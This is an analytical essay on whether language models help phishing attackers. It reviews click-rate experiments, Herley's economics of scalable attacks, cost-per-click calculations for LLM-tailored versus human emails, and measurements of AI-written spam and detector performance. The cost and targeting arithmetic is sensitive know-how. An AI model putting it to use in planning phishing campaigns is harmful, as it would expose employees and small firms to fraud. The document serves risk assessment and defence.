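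Heiding and colleagues tested Hazell's idea of screening mail with LLMs on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each email was, it caught 97% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment on volunteers. Claude's result is promising, but 18 legitimate emails are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. No organisation could use a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, but such a filter would still have about a 15% chance of raising no false alarms in this test.

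The table gives the click rates from the four experiments that directly compared LLM-written and human-written emails. Rates from different rows aren't comparable, because the recipients differed in how they were chosen and what they expected. All the models tested are well behind current ones.

| Experiment | Sample | Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Heiding test, in Schneier on Security | 112 participants | GPT-4 | LLM, expert method, or both | LLM 37%, expert method 74%, both 62% |
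| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university employees | GPT-4 | LLM and a communications professional on matched topics | LLM 12.2%, human 10.9% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for research | Tailored AI emails, one expert email, and spam | AI 54%, AI with human help 56%, experts 54%, spam 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Open models of up to 14 billion parameters; GPT-4o for the generic email | Tailored and generic emails, each by an LLM and by people | Tailored: LLM 10.4%, human 24.2%. Generic: LLM 3.7%, human 4.1% |

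## How much do language models help phishing attackers?

The experiments on real recipients are most informative about persuasion. Emails that LLMs tailored to their recipients were more persuasive than generic ones. Current models can probably do better than those tested, but none of the experiments clearly shows that an LLM is more persuasive than a skilled person who tailors each email. The argument that LLMs help attackers depends more on lower costs than on greater persuasiveness.

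### What a click costs

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), written long before attackers had LLMs, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Generic phishing is scalable because sending the same email to twice as many people costs hardly any more. Herley classes spear phishing as non-scalable because it takes effort for each target, so its cost rises in proportion to the number of targets.

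His earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), explains that an attacker who works on each target reaches far fewer people, and has to make up for it by choosing people worth more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so the targeted attacker ignores almost everyone. Herley thought this helped explain why so many people neglect basic security and come to no harm.

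Hazell built on that paper when he argued that cheap tailoring could make ordinary people worth targeting.

This rough comparison uses figures from the Braunschweig experiment by Czybik and colleagues, but the calculation is not in their paper. Their LLM emails cost about $0.03 each and had a click rate of 10%, or about $0.30 per click. Their researcher spent seven minutes on each email and had a click rate of 24.2%. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that is $3.50 per email and about $14.50 per click. The template rows in the table assume that someone spends an hour on one generic email and that 5% of recipients click, which is roughly the click rate of the university's password-reset message among people with public information about them.

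| Emails | Recipients | Cost | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by an LLM | 100 | $3 | 10 | $0.30 |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | $350 | 24 | $14.46 |
| One human template | 100 | $30 | 5 | $6.00 |
| Tailored by an LLM | 4,000 | $120 | 400 | $0.30 |
| Tailored by a person | 4,000 | $14,000 | 968 | $14.46 |
| One human template | 4,000 | $30 | 200 | $0.15 |

Each click costs about 48 times as much with the researcher's emails as with the LLM's. Even if the researcher earned only $3 an hour, the ratio would be nearly five. But an attacker targeting 100 particular people would get 24 clicks with the researcher's emails and only 10 with the LLM's. The extra clicks cost about $24 each, which is a low price if the targets are finance directors.

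For mass phishing the saving mostly disappears, because a person writes a template only once. Beyond 2,000 recipients, each click costs less with the template than with emails tailored by an LLM. An LLM could write the template too, but that would save at most $30, or less than a cent for each of 4,000 recipients. Even the 16 hours that IBM's team usually spends on an email would cost less than half a cent per recipient if the email went to 100,000 people. An LLM helps the mass phisher mainly by getting more clicks from the same list. In the table, tailoring adds 200 clicks for $90.

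These figures cover only research and writing. Forty hours of programming at the same wage would raise the LLM's cost per click in the larger campaign from $0.30 to $3.30, although the attacker could reuse the program. Herley argues that an attacker's costs also include the work of turning access into money. If following up each click took another $10 of work, the LLM's cost advantage would fall from 48-fold to about 2.4-fold. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, but that figure also depends on how much a successful attack earns.

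### Who becomes worth attacking

Attackers can be less choosy when emails cost less. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to make money. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. By comparison, Herley's figures make a positive mammogram only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

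By the Braunschweig figures, an LLM's email costs about 117 times less than the researcher's and is 2.4 times less likely to get a click. If nothing else changed, the trait in Herley's example would need to be only about ten times as common. That is a large change, and it puts numbers on Hazell's argument.

Phishing is still profitable only if the target is worth more than the attack costs. Herley reports that criminals were paying $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers in developed countries, or $0.10 to $0.18 each. An attacker who only wanted to resell infected home computers would lose money even if each click cost just $0.30. Those prices are more than a decade old, and access to a company's network can be worth far more.

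### The evidence on skill

None of the phishing experiments described here compared novices who had an LLM with novices who didn't. Hazell and Carruthers, each judging from their own experience, disagreed about whether LLMs would help novices. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco mention trials of how much LLMs help people, but those trials used capture-the-flag contests, in which participants solve hacking puzzles.

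The Braunschweig system also leaves the question open. Czybik and colleagues call it straightforward to implement, but they are security researchers, and their small models often wrote badly structured emails until the team trained them further. A novice using a leading commercial model might have much less work to do.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe a case reported by Anthropic. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in a campaign of data theft and extortion against 17 organisations within a month. This is good evidence that AI can do technical work its user couldn't have done alone. But the work was breaking into networks, and phishing needed less expertise to begin with. A case report also can't show what the same criminal would have managed with bought tools or a hired accomplice.

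### The sceptical case

Even if all the savings on writing are real, they may not matter much. Carruthers told TechRepublic in 2023 that phishing already gave attackers a strong return without AI. Attackers also need domains, fake pages and a way past filters, and then they have to turn a stolen password into money.

Herley thinks this last step is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a way the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. If thieves are short of mules, doubling the supply of stolen passwords earns them little.

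A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a breach. In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of the people who clicked went on to enter data, whoever had written the email. Czybik and colleagues warn that one compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation's systems. The warning is fair, but it weakens the case for tailoring emails. If 5% of people click on a generic email and each decides independently, a campaign against 100 employees has a 99% chance of at least one click. Tailoring matters more against a small firm. With ten employees, the chance is about 40% for a generic email, 65% for the LLM's tailored emails and 94% for the researcher's.

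Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the most general version of the sceptical argument. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Testing what an LLM can do identifies the hazard but only partly shows how often it will occur. Criminals are also more likely to adopt a capability if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people, is easy to use and gets past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

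Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, even though phishing emails meet most of the conditions for adoption. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. Heiding and colleagues point to a steep rise in the FBI's figures from 2019 to 2023, but by Lukošiūtė and Swanda's account, nearly all of it happened before ChatGPT could have contributed. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden fall, after which its counts were stable. It attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free domain names.

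Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing is probably not what limits phishing. They add that people could already write the kind of emails LLMs produce, and that LLMs bring in few new attackers because the rest of the operation still takes expertise and infrastructure. The Freenom episode suggests that cheap domains mattered a great deal, but it doesn't rule out an effect from writing, and a count of attacks doesn't measure whether each attack worked better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that attackers may just be adopting LLMs gradually.

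Some attackers may not want convincing emails. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that attackers lose money on people who respond but never pay, so they benefit from an obviously dubious email that puts off everyone except the most gullible. This makes sense for a scam that takes weeks of correspondence, but much less for a fake login page, where an extra visitor creates no extra work for the attacker. The argument would also be weaker for long scams if an LLM handled the correspondence.

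Hazell's point about targets holds despite most of these objections. If attackers start sending tailored emails to people who used to get only generic ones, clerks and small firms could suffer more of the harm even if the total number of attacks stays the same. Many ordinary people could be targeted this way, since Czybik and colleagues found public information about 52% of the Braunschweig employees.

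It is hard to tell whether such a shift has begun, because companies' counts of spear phishing differ widely. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the email security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails. Darktrace classed 41% of the phishing emails it detected in 2025 as spear phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify*. The two companies almost certainly define the term differently.

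### LLM-written emails in real attacks

Attackers use LLMs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite reports from OpenAI and Google's threat intelligence team that attackers have used them for phishing and to research victims. Jackson and colleagues list the FBI, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the official bodies that have drawn attention to criminal uses of AI, including for scams. These reports give little indication of how common such use is.

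The best measurement of AI use in unwanted and malicious emails comes from a study by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda for the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they ran a detector of AI-written text on such emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails that predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could measure the detector's false-alarm rate by counting how many of those it flagged.

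By April 2025, the detector classified 51% of spam as AI-generated, and 14% of business email compromise emails, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee to make a payment. Spam includes plain advertising, so the 51% figure doesn't measure the share of phishing emails written by AI. The lower figure for business email compromise also fits poorly with Hazell's argument, because attackers were using LLMs less in the attacks that demand the most precision.

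The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but they conveyed no more urgency. Barracuda infers that attackers mainly use LLMs to polish their emails, and possibly their English, rather than to change tactics. Attackers also appear to generate several versions of a message to see which works best. The clearest gain in skill may therefore be for attackers who write poor English. Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, said the findings were not "something to panic over—yet". Lukošiūtė and Swanda had described adoption as low, which is no longer true of spam, but the finding about tactics fits their view.

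Barracuda thinks the polished wording probably helps emails get past filters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *SoK*, a survey of research on LLM-written phishing. Nine of the ten detectors they tested did worse on LLM-written text than on human text, but they caution that the two sets of text differed in other ways too. The results also varied widely between detectors. One caught 7% of the phishing emails written by a DeepSeek model and another caught 88%. The tests concentrated on text, while a real mail service can also check the sender and the link.

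### Why the share of AI-written emails doesn't measure harm

Suppose a criminal who used to write 1,000 phishing emails a week has an LLM write them instead, and just as many people fall for them. The share of AI-written emails goes from zero to 100%, but the harm stays the same. A handful of well-aimed LLM emails could also do great damage without visibly changing the share.

Darktrace's claim of a 135% rise, which Hazell repeated, is even further from a measure of harm. It comes from Heinemeyer (2023), *Cyber Security Threats*, a post on the company's blog, and refers to "novel social engineering attacks", which Darktrace defines as emails whose language differs strongly from that of other phishing emails. Darktrace inferred that AI was responsible for the unusual wording, but a new scam written entirely by people could produce the same rise. Heinemeyer gives no starting number, so the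 increase could have been from a handful of emails or from a large share of them.

According to the same post, the total number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release, while attacks that relied on malicious links had declined. AI may still have caused the more unusual wording, but these figures are not evidence that customers suffered more harm.

Darktrace still uses the measure. In its report on 2025, as summarised in the trade journal DRJ, novel social engineering rose from 32% to 38%, which the company again presents as a sign of AI use. Chen and colleagues quote a much higher figure from the security training company KnowBe4, which found signs of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. The numbers differ because the companies look for different signs in different collections of email.

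Chen and colleagues cite an FBI figure that comes closer to measuring harm. Reported losses linked to phishing that involved LLMs came to more than $10.3 million in 2025. The true total may be much higher, because many victims can't know whether an LLM wrote the email that fooled them. But some victims would have lost the money to a human-written email anyway, so even a complete total wouldn't measure marginal risk.

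Chen and colleagues also write that AI-enabled phishing operations have achieved click rates of up to 54%, against about 12% for traditional campaigns. They cite a Microsoft security post from April 2026 and give no sample size. Both percentages match those in Heiding and colleagues' experiment on 101 volunteers. If the figures come from that experiment, the 54% is based on only 26 people and the 12% is for ordinary spam. The human experts' email did as well as the AI's in the same experiment.
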